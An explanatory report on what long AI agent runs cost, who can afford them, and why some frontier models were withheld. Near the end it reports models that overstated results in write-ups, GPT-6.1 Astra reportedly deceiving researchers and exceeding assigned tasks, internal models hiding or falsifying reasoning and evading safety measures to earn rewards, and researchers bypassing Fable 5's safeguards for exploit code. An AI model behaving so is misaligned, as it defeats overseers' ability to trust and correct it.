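The main measurement behind this conclusion used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

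AI isn't necessarily the cause of the faster pace, since Anthropic also has far more money and chips than it used to. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. At that share, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate if the pace has doubled, or to about 1.3 times if it has risen 1.4-fold.

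Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. The redactions show that Anthropic highly values its knowledge of how to do research faster, which customers don't get when they buy the finished model.

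Anthropic's public estimate in August was more definite than its private one. In its published risk report, it described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

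The difference matters because Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

### What could slow the loop down

Research includes work that AI can't yet speed up, and this limits the overall gain. If AI does a share f of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

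1 / (1 − f + f/k).

An AI that works ten times as fast as people would have to take over about half of all research work to speed up research 1.8-fold. Even an infinitely fast AI could at most double the pace if it took over exactly half. Waiting for experiments is one likely limit. If experiments take a third of the time and can't go any faster, research can speed up threefold at most.

The same limit makes it hard to judge progress by how much code a company writes. Kwa, a METR researcher, used Anthropic's code output to model how much more productive its researchers had become, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One reader, discussing the model, considered a team that used to spend half its time coding and needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the team could spend all its time on the other work, so its code output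 would double and then stop rising. If output more than doubles, the team is probably replacing other work with extra code, and each additional line may contribute less than before.

These limits could loosen as researchers redesign their work around what AI does well. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Agents may also run short of good ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they had prior information about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

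*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents took on the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

This evidence is compatible with METR's. Epoch and the case studies tested whether agents can replace researchers, while METR asked whether Anthropic's researchers make faster progress with agents' help. Agents that never have an original idea can still speed up a company by quickly building and testing people's ideas. In that case, the supply of good human ideas would limit the loop, and buying more tokens would not remove the limit. But these studies were small, and the two clearest failures on Epoch's test were by models from mid-2026 or earlier,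 so newer models may already do better.

### Creating a capability, using it first and using it at all

A large research budget matters most for creating new capabilities. Reproducing existing ones costs much less. At an annual rate, MiniMax spent about $190 million on research computation and Z.ai about $370 million, while Anthropic spent 11 to 22 times as much. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them from Chinese developers, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average. Followers can use published methods, skip experiments that have already failed elsewhere, and train their models on the output of better ones. The developers of the very best open-weight models may, however, have larger budgets than MiniMax and Z.ai.

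Being first to use a capability is worth more if it speeds up research. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. If the model doubles the pace of research, the developer does six months' work in that time and gains three months on a rival without such help. With a speed-up of 1.4, it gains about five weeks. Once the model is on sale, rivals can use it in their own research, and the lead stops growing until the developer has a better model internally. A developer that keeps its best model to itself can keep gaining until a rival builds one as good.

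Most organisations only want to use a capability and don't mind getting it a few months late, so they need enough money for a run and access to a model that can do the work, but not a research budget. Money doesn't always secure that access. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, but Anthropic offers Mythos only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

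## Who can pay for long runs today?

Most people with a credit card can pay for one long run. The 300-call run in the worked bill costs $17, and rebuilding the gotree toolkit cost $251. Everyday use is cheaper. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a Microsoft study of sampled traffic from the coding tool GitHub Copilot in June 2026, covers 13 million sessions and 95 trillion tokens, or about 7.3 million tokens per session. If all those tokens were cache reads at Fable 5.2's price, the average session would cost about $1.50, so a few dollars is a fair guess for the whole bill. Cost becomes a constraint when a job takes billions of tokens or when someone wants to run many agents at once.

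### What a $200 subscription pays for

Individuals rarely pay list prices. They can buy a flat monthly plan with a weekly usage limit, and heavy users get tokens worth far more than the plan's price. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, bought one of each plan that Anthropic and OpenAI sell and ran long coding tasks until it hit the weekly limits. It published the results in a June 2026 thread on X, which PulseAugur reproduces in part. A fully used $200 plan provided up to $8,000 worth of tokens a month at Anthropic and $14,000 at OpenAI, according to TechSpot.

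Those amounts are at list prices, so they overstate what the plans cost the developers. SemiAnalysis assumed that both companies make a gross margin of 75% when they sell tokens individually, which puts the serving cost at 25% of the list price. Suppose a plan costs P a month and allows usage worth L at list prices, and serving costs a share c of the list price. The developer breaks even when customers use, on average, this share of their allowance:

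P / (c × L).

| $200 plan | Most usage, at list prices | Cost to serve it | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Max 20x | $8,000 | $2,000 | 10% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro 20x | $14,000 | $3,500 | 5.7% |

The smaller plans allow half as much usage per dollar, so they break even when subscribers use twice as large a share of their allowance. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* puts that share at 20% for Anthropic's smaller plans and 11.4% for OpenAI's.

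Flat plans can therefore make money as long as most subscribers use little of what they pay for. Someone who asks a few questions a day covers part of the bill for someone who runs agents overnight. The programmer Simon Willison calls himself a moderately heavy user in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. In 30 days he used $2,180 worth of tokens on two plans that cost him $100 each. On SemiAnalysis's assumption, serving him cost the two companies about $545.

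These estimates are rough and have already changed. By July, according to Fireside Alpha (2026), SemiAnalysis analysts valued the usage included in OpenAI's $200 plan at about $12,000 and put Anthropic's gross margin above 85%. At an 85% margin, the Claude plan would break even if subscribers used about 17% of their allowance, rather than 10%.

Agents raise average use, which ends the subsidy. Plans that charged by the message were the most exposed to this increase. *GitHub Copilot Tokenpocalypse, Bun's Rust Port Hint & Karpathy's Three New Horizons* (2026) describes a customer on a $40 Copilot plan whose single message kept an agent running for about seven hours and used more than 60 million tokens. After 15 messages, he had used an estimated $221 of computation, and the plan allowed 1,500 messages a month.

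Developers responded by charging for what customers use. *The Subsidy Era* (kamilkrauspe, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved billing for its coding agent from messages to tokens in April, and that GitHub announced that all Copilot plans would switch to credits on June 1. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reports that Anthropic introduced metered caps on agent use on June 14. A chip shortage gives developers more reason to charge by use, because a developer short of capacity could sell the same tokens to someone else at list price.

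### What three large rewrites cost

Translating an old program into a new language is a good test of what long runs cost, because companies have published what they paid. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) explains that rewrites suit agents unusually well because the existing program serves as the specification, although agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down.

| Project | Lines of code | Time | AI bill | AI bill per line |
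|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaunchDarkly's targeting interface | 66,000 (old code) | 6 weeks | $10,000 (budget) | $0.15 |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | 800,000 (new code) | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | $0.15 |
| Bun | 535,000 (old code) | 11 days | About $165,000 | $0.31 |

A firm with a few dozen employees can afford the smallest project. *Exorcism of the Haunted Codebase* (Harbaugh and Davis, 2026) describes how the software company LaunchDarkly took on its oldest and most feared interface code, which had accumulated twelve years of problems.

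GitHub's project replaced the runtime, the program that runs Copilot's agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that teammates reviewed the work and built the software that connects the runtime to other programs, although GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. The lead engineer, Stephen Toub, counted about three weeks of his own time in addition to the tokens, and estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents. The $120,000 comes to about $1,650 per working day of the project, less than the $2,400 a day that the median OpenAI researcher uses.

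Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and the engineer who led its rewrite works for Anthropic. At the peak, 64 copies of a pre-release version of Fable 5 ran at once. According to Bun's figures, the rewrite used 5.9 billion tokens of uncached input, 690 million of output and 72 billion of cache reads. At Fable 5's list prices, these tokens cost $59,000, $34,500 and $72,000, which add up to the published figure. The sum leaves out the surcharge for writing to the cache, which could add as much as $15,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, the same tokens would cost about $89,000, mostly because cache reads are cheaper.

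The lead engineer thought that three people who knew the code well would have needed a year. If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, the agents' bill was about 18% of the human cost. He also said the team would never have done the work by hand, so the realistic alternative was to leave the old code in place. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff don't pay for their tokens. If serving costs a quarter of the list price, the project cost Anthropic about $41,000.

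Migrating code by hand cost far more. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* estimates that the software company Sentry spent $2 million to $4 million in 2021 converting 95,000 lines, or $21 to $42 per line. Comparing that with the AI bills of 15 to 31 cents per line exaggerates the saving, because those bills leave out the engineers' pay and any later repairs. Bun's bill covers only the period up to the day the team merged the new code. Since then, the team has fixed 19 known regressions (faults the old version did not have) and completed 11 rounds of security review. The project also had a test suite with more than a million checks, and a firm without one would have to pay people to write tests or read the code.

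### How companies ration tokens

A company can afford projects like these and still overspend on everyday use. Uber spent its annual budget for two coding agents in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. Evans (2026) finds the overrun unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in late 2025, before coding agents worked well.

Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, interviewed more than 50 of SemiAnalysis's customers and other firms about their spending. Most had a hard cap, but the caps varied widely:

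| Company | Usual limit per employee |
|---|---|
| Large American aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 a month |
| Large pharmaceutical company | $500 a month |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 a month for junior staff, $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month |

At the aerospace company, some heavy users used up the month's $250 in four days. The company had also turned off the expensive Opus 4.8 model. A travel-technology company with 1,500 employees, 800 of them engineers, spends a little under $10 million a year on AI. It changed the default model from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, but some senior employees can spend tens of thousands of dollars a month.

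These caps limit long runs more than the companies' finances do. At $1,500 a month, one employee's allowance would take nearly seven years to cover GitHub's rewrite. A manager has to approve a run of that size as a project. An airline in the interviews already does this, setting each project's token budget, along with travel and contractors, as a share of expected revenue.

Huang and colleagues argue that the stories about overruns are exaggerated, and blame poor incentives for the worst of them. Meta employees competed on a ranking of token use, some by leaving agents to do pointless research for hours. The company used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for about 280 billion, more than three times as many as the whole Bun port used. Most employees elsewhere don't come near their caps. SemiAnalysis sells research to AI investors, but its figures support Huang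 and colleagues' argument. Among customers of Ramp, a business payments company, the median firm spent $136 per employee per year on AI. Firms at the 90th percentile spent about $7,300, and those at the 99th almost $90,000.

### Universities, independent evaluators and governments

An evaluator has to run many tasks several times on several models, so its bill grows much faster than the bill of a user who needs one good result. Some tests are still cheap. AA-Briefcase, the private test of long office work, has 91 tasks. Arize put Fable 5's cost at about $31 per task in June, and Artificial Analysis later reported $22.30, so one full run costs about $2,000 to $2,800. Ten attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $7,100 per model at $10 an attempt.

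Tests whose runs last days cost far more. METR's speedrun experiment allowed each agent to spend up to $10,000, so running six models once each could have cost $60,000. The longest run on MirrorCode cost $2,600. A university that wanted ten attempts at each of ten programs that difficult would pay $260,000 for one model and $1.3 million for five, which is more than many research grants. It would probably make fewer attempts and accept wider error bars, or test only cheaper models.

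Free tokens from developers remove much of this cost, and METR accepted them for its work at Anthropic. But an evaluator that accepts free tokens depends on the company it is evaluating, which could provide fewer next time. Even an evaluator with enough money needs experts to judge open-ended work and the developer's permission to test a model before release.

A national government can afford any run described so far. An agency may not be able to, particularly if it fixes its budget a year ahead, as Uber did. Agencies also handle secret or personal data that they may not be allowed to send to a company's servers. They can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on their own servers.

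### What it takes to host Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes.

The server also needs memory for the intermediate results of every transcript it is working on, which are large for agents. Whether one eight-chip server is enough depends on the chip:

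| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Memory in eight chips | Left after loading Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | Too small |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.13 TB | Too small |
| B200 | 180 GB | 1.44 TB | 0.04 TB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2.30 TB | 0.90 TB |

The B200 server can hold the weights but has almost no room for long transcripts, so in practice the model needs a B300 server or two smaller ones.

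Rents depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. Eight chips use 192 chip-hours a day, which costs $576 at the illustrative rate of $3 per chip-hour used earlier, $960 at $5, and $1,536 at $8. At $5, a year costs about $350,000. Many small firms could pay for a week, and most large firms could pay for a year.

The cost of each run depends on how busy the server is. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request contains. Those chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, which works out to 25 to 1,000 tokens per second per H100. Agents have long transcripts, so the low end is the safer guide. Eight chips at 25 tokens per second produce 17 million tokens a day, enough for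 144 runs like the worked example, each of which writes 120,000 tokens. At $960 a day, each run costs about $7. The true figure could be well above or below that, because a B300 is much faster than an H100 but Kimi K3 is a bigger model than K2.6.

Renting a server to run only one agent is poor value. If 64 agents ran throughout the 11 days of the Bun port, each wrote about 11 tokens per second. At that speed, the worked run takes three hours. Renting the server for that long costs $118, seven times Fable 5.2's list price for the same run. At $960 a day, the server is cheaper than Fable 5.2 only if it completes more than 57 runs a day.

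Small users can instead buy an open-weight model's tokens from a hosting company, which keeps its servers busy by sharing them among customers. On AA-Briefcase, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $2.40 per task, so $960 would pay for 400 tasks. Hosting a model privately makes more sense for an organisation that has steady work for it or needs to keep its data and use of the model confidential.

### One run or a workforce

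An agent that costs $10 an hour costs $87,600 a year if it never stops, and 10,000 of them cost

10,000 × $10 × 8,760 hours = $876 million a year.

The hourly rate is realistic for a frontier model. With 64 agents running for 11 days, the Bun port cost $9.77 per agent-hour at list prices. Dividing other budgets by $10 shows how different the actors are:

| Budget | Agent-hours at $10 | Agents running nonstop |
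|---|---|---|
| $250 a month, the aerospace company's cap | 25 a month | 0.03 |
| $1,500 a month, Uber's cap | 150 a month | 0.2 |
| $8,000 a month, the list value of a fully used Claude plan | 800 a month | 1.1 |
| $10 million a year, the travel company | 1 million a year | 114 |
| $876 million a year | 87.6 million a year | 10,000 |

An Uber employee who uses the full cap can run one agent for roughly the working hours in a month. Before Anthropic began metering agent use, a subscriber on a $200 plan could in principle have run one around the clock.

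Few organisations could pay for the bottom row. Governments of rich countries and the largest companies could, though they would negotiate discounts or use cheaper models for simpler work. A frontier developer pays the serving cost, so the same workforce would cost it about $219 million, at a quarter of the list price. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised spending on computing in the first nine months of 2026.

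Someone also has to find useful jobs for 10,000 agents, keep them from duplicating each other's work and check the results. If checking takes one minute of a person's time per agent-hour, it adds up to about 1.5 million hours a year, or around 730 full-time employees.

### When money isn't enough

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand was growing about 10-fold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concludes that a shortage was close or had already begun. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, so if supply had started at twice demand, demand would have caught up in seven to nine months.

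Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison is difficult, partly because tokens from large and small models take very different amounts of computation. But companies were reporting shortages by then. According to kamilkrauspe, Amazon's cloud business told shareholders in April that it lacked the capacity to meet all demand, and Anthropic told Fortune that computing was a constraint across the industry.

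When demand exceeds supply, sellers can raise prices, but they can also ration capacity by lowering usage limits, slowing responses, or favouring customers with long contracts. Someone who can afford a run may then have to wait for it. A single run can fit in almost anywhere, but a workforce of agents needs reserved capacity. At the speed of the agents in the Bun port, 10,000 agents would write about 113,000 tokens per second. That is only 0.02% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of world capacity, but it would occupy about 4,500 H100 chips if each chip produced 25 tokens per second. A buyer who needs that many chips next week may not find them at any ordinary price.

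Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Someone who runs an open-weight model can use the remaining capacity if its owners aren't already using it. A customer who needs Fable 5.2 can't use that capacity, because only Anthropic and its cloud partners serve the model.

### Will access become more unequal?

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a homeless person drink the same Coke. Ord said AI had been similar, since nearly everyone used much the same models. "I think that era is over," he said, pointing to a new OpenAI subscription that cost ten times as much as the old one.

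Ord's worry follows from the difference between training, which a developer pays for once, and inference, which someone pays for on every run. If a model needed 10,000 times as much inference to reach some level of ability, work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000, and only rich users could buy it at first. He expected such prices to fall, and thought how fast they fell would determine when the ability spread through society.

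Sharp and colleagues call the wider problem "agentic inequality", which includes differences in whether people have agents, how many they have, and how good those agents are.

The main reply is that prices fall and cheaper models catch up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved with each era. It was 8.5 months in the second era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and 4.8 months in the third, when Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

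This is good evidence that poorer users now get models as good as the previous best ones sooner than they used to. It is weaker evidence about their access to today's best models, because the leading developers had released newer ones by the time the others caught up. Although Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the study's combined measure, SemiAnalysis's own staff preferred Fable for daily work.

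A student and a bank see the same list price for a model on general sale, such as Fable 5.2, and a $17 run gives them the same thing, but the bank can also buy ten thousand runs. Among Ramp's customers, the 99th-percentile firm spends about 660 times as much on AI per employee as the median one. This gap overstates the difference in what firms could afford. Most employees with a budget leave some of it unspent, so much of the gap reflects how much firms want to use AI.

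Whether lower prices make up for unequal access depends on what people use agents for. A patient who wants to understand a diagnosis benefits from cheaper agents, no matter how many the hospital has. But if one side in a lawsuit can afford a hundred times as many agents as the other to search documents and prepare arguments, a tenfold fall in price lets both sides run ten times as many, and the ratio stays at a hundred to one. The poorer side catches up only if extra agents eventually stop helping.

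## Has expense kept frontier models from being released?

Rich and poor customers can buy the same Fable 5.2, but some of the strongest models are not on general sale, possibly because they cost too much to run.

Serving cost alone is a weak reason to withhold a model, because the developer can set a price above that cost and let buyers decide whether the model is worth it. Expense keeps a model off the market only if too few people would pay that price to make selling it worthwhile.

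A developer may have other reasons to hold a model back. It may lack the chips to serve everyone who would pay, it may think the model is dangerous, or a government may demand it. Each reason should lead to a different pattern of access:

| Reason | Who gets access | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost | Anyone who pays a high price | Cheaper serving, or a cheaper model that does the same work |
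| Lack of capacity | Anyone, but with usage limits, queues or higher prices | More chips |
| Danger | People the developer has vetted, or everyone with some uses blocked | Better safeguards or test results |
| Government demand | Whoever the government allows | A government decision |

The reasons for withholding a model can overlap, since a government may step in because it thinks the model is dangerous. A company's explanation is weak evidence, because calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound more impressive than calling it too expensive to run. Its terms of access are more informative.

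### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was unlikely to damage the company's internal systems, then let staff start using it on February 24, 2026. On April 7 it announced that it would not put the model on general sale. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software through Project Glasswing, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

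Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, attributes the decision to restrict the model "largely" to its hacking skills. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and work out how to exploit them, without human help. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction.

The word "largely" allows for other reasons, and the price was high. The 300-call run in the worked bill would have cost about $137 on Mythos Preview, assuming cache reads cost a tenth of the input price, compared with $17 on Fable 5.2. But plenty of companies would pay $137 for a useful run. A year earlier, OpenAI had sold GPT-4.5 to any developer at an even higher price per token.

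A shortage of chips is a more plausible second reason, since Anthropic may not have had enough to serve such a large model to all its customers. But Anthropic also limited its partners to using the model for cybersecurity work, which a chip shortage alone would not explain. Danger is therefore the best explanation for the restricted release, though limited capacity may have contributed.

### The same model at the same price

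On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Like the 5.1 versions, they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions never triggered this switch. Mythos 5 had no such block on hacking, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

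Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two further releases:

| Release date (2026) | Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | Vetted organisations |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | Anyone |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 | Vetted organisations |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Anyone |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Vetted organisations |
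| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Anyone |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Vetted organisations |

Anthropic's vetting, not price, keeps people from using Mythos. Anyone can run the same underlying model as Fable for the same price, but someone who fails the vetting can't get Mythos at any price. Serving cost can't explain the difference in access either, because Fable probably costs slightly more to serve, as Anthropic has to run more classifiers alongside it. The price of Mythos has fallen by 68% since April, and the public still can't buy it.

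The two versions perform almost identically where the safeguards don't intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic found that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, although those tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the period before June, because the price fell and the safeguards improved between April and June. Either change could have made a general release possible. Anthropic's earlier statements and actions suggest that it was waiting for better safeguards rather than a lower price. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that when Anthropic first previewed these models, it said wider access would depend on sufficient safeguards. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other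 teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards. To release the model sooner, it also accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests.

### Where capacity did limit access

Developers who paid by the token could use Fable 5 without restriction from the first day. Subscribers could use it at no extra cost until June 22. After that, Anthropic planned to charge them separately, and to include the model in subscriptions again once the company had enough capacity.

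Either a chip shortage or a high serving cost would lead a company to limit subscribers first, because extra use on a flat plan brings in no extra money. Anthropic promised to restore access when capacity allowed, which suggests that chips were the main problem. Fable 5.2 is now available on its paid subscriptions. Even in June, the limits affected how people paid for the model and how much they could use it, but anyone willing to pay the list price could still buy it.

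### Nineteen days under export controls

A US government order led Anthropic to withdraw both models three days after their release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, including those living in the United States (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

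Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that even Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time. This account comes from a company defending its own product, but neither side's concerns were about price.

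The order in which the models returned also suggests that price was not what kept them offline. On June 26, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported Fable 5's worldwide return on July 1. The two models cost the same, but Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned first, to users the government had approved.

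Capacity was still a problem when the controls ended. Until July 7, subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance, and after that they had to pay extra.

### A model that did cost too much

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing a model because of its expense. OpenAI released it in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it giant and expensive. He said the company had run out of chips, so customers on the $200 plan got it first and those on the $20 plan had to wait.

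In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July. It recommended that developers switch to GPT-4.1, which performed as well or better on many tasks and cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Some developers missed GPT-4.5's writing style, but most lost little capability and paid far less.

Expense can lead a company to withdraw a model, but it didn't stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-4.5. OpenAI set a price that reflected the model's size, and withdrew it only when a much cheaper model could do most of the same work. A model with no cheaper equivalent is more likely to stay on sale, because customers who need it have no substitute.

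Expense may also affect releases in ways the public would never learn about. A developer that expects a model to be too expensive to serve can train a smaller one instead, or use the large one only to help train cheaper models.

### OpenAI's three decisions in 2026

OpenAI held back or limited three models in 2026, and none of the reports about them gives cost as the reason. The first was GPT-5.6, in June. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the administration made the request because of security concerns. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, publicly argued against restricting access to American models, saying it would undermine the country's strategy for winning the AI race.

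In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI then concluded that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that this meant GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step.

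OpenAI released the model anyway on September 3, with stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. As with Fable and Mythos, the danger delayed the model and limited what most customers could do with it, but did not prevent its release.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, the ability that matters most for long runs. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report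 that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra for $50 per million output tokens when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and by late November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra for $40. Both models belong to the same family as GPT-6.1 Astra, and both were evidently cheap enough to sell. A cost problem with GPT-6.1 Astra is still possible, because OpenAI has not published what it cost to serve.

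### What employees told Axios

The strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI are still unreleased. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of November 24, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

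Their fears are about control. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write false reasoning to satisfy whoever is checking.

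The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say what share of employees agrees with them. But neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Altman had already said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as intended.

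Some employees also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, which suggests they expect the models to make money if released and don't consider them too expensive to sell. Parekh estimates that the 36-hour research run on an unreleased Anthropic model would have cost about $3,900 at Mythos Preview's output price. The model's true serving cost is unknown, but a mid-sized company could pay several times that estimate for a valuable result.

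One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

### Could a developer earn more by keeping a model?

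A developer might keep its best model to itself for profit as well as safety. If chips are scarce, and an hour of research on a chip is worth more to the developer than an hour of serving customers earns, the developer gains by moving the chip to research.

The worked bill gives a rough value for R. At 25 output tokens per second, the low estimate used earlier for an open-weight model, a chip generates 90,000 tokens an hour. That is three quarters of the 120,000 output tokens in the $17 run, so R is about $12.60 an hour at Fable 5.2's prices. Research could plausibly be worth more than that. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $850 million a week in the first nine months of 2026, so reaching the next model a few weeks earlier could be worth billions.

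But a developer in this position can also raise its prices. If V were $50 an hour, Anthropic could match it by charging about four times as much for Fable 5.2, or $32 and $160 per million tokens. Some customers would probably pay that for work no other model could do. A chip shortage is therefore a reason to raise prices and sell less, and would justify withholding the model from sale only in an extreme case.

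A second problem with the argument is that choosing how many chips to give customers is separate from choosing which model to run on them. If Anthropic keeps a new model to itself and its customers use the same chips to run an older one, it has freed no chips for research. It would usually earn more per chip by selling customers the better model.

Keeping a model secret makes more sense as a way to protect a research lead, or to stop competitors from copying the model's abilities, which Fable 5's classifiers are already designed to prevent. But the developer would then be withholding the model because of competition, and a fall in serving cost would not lead to its release.

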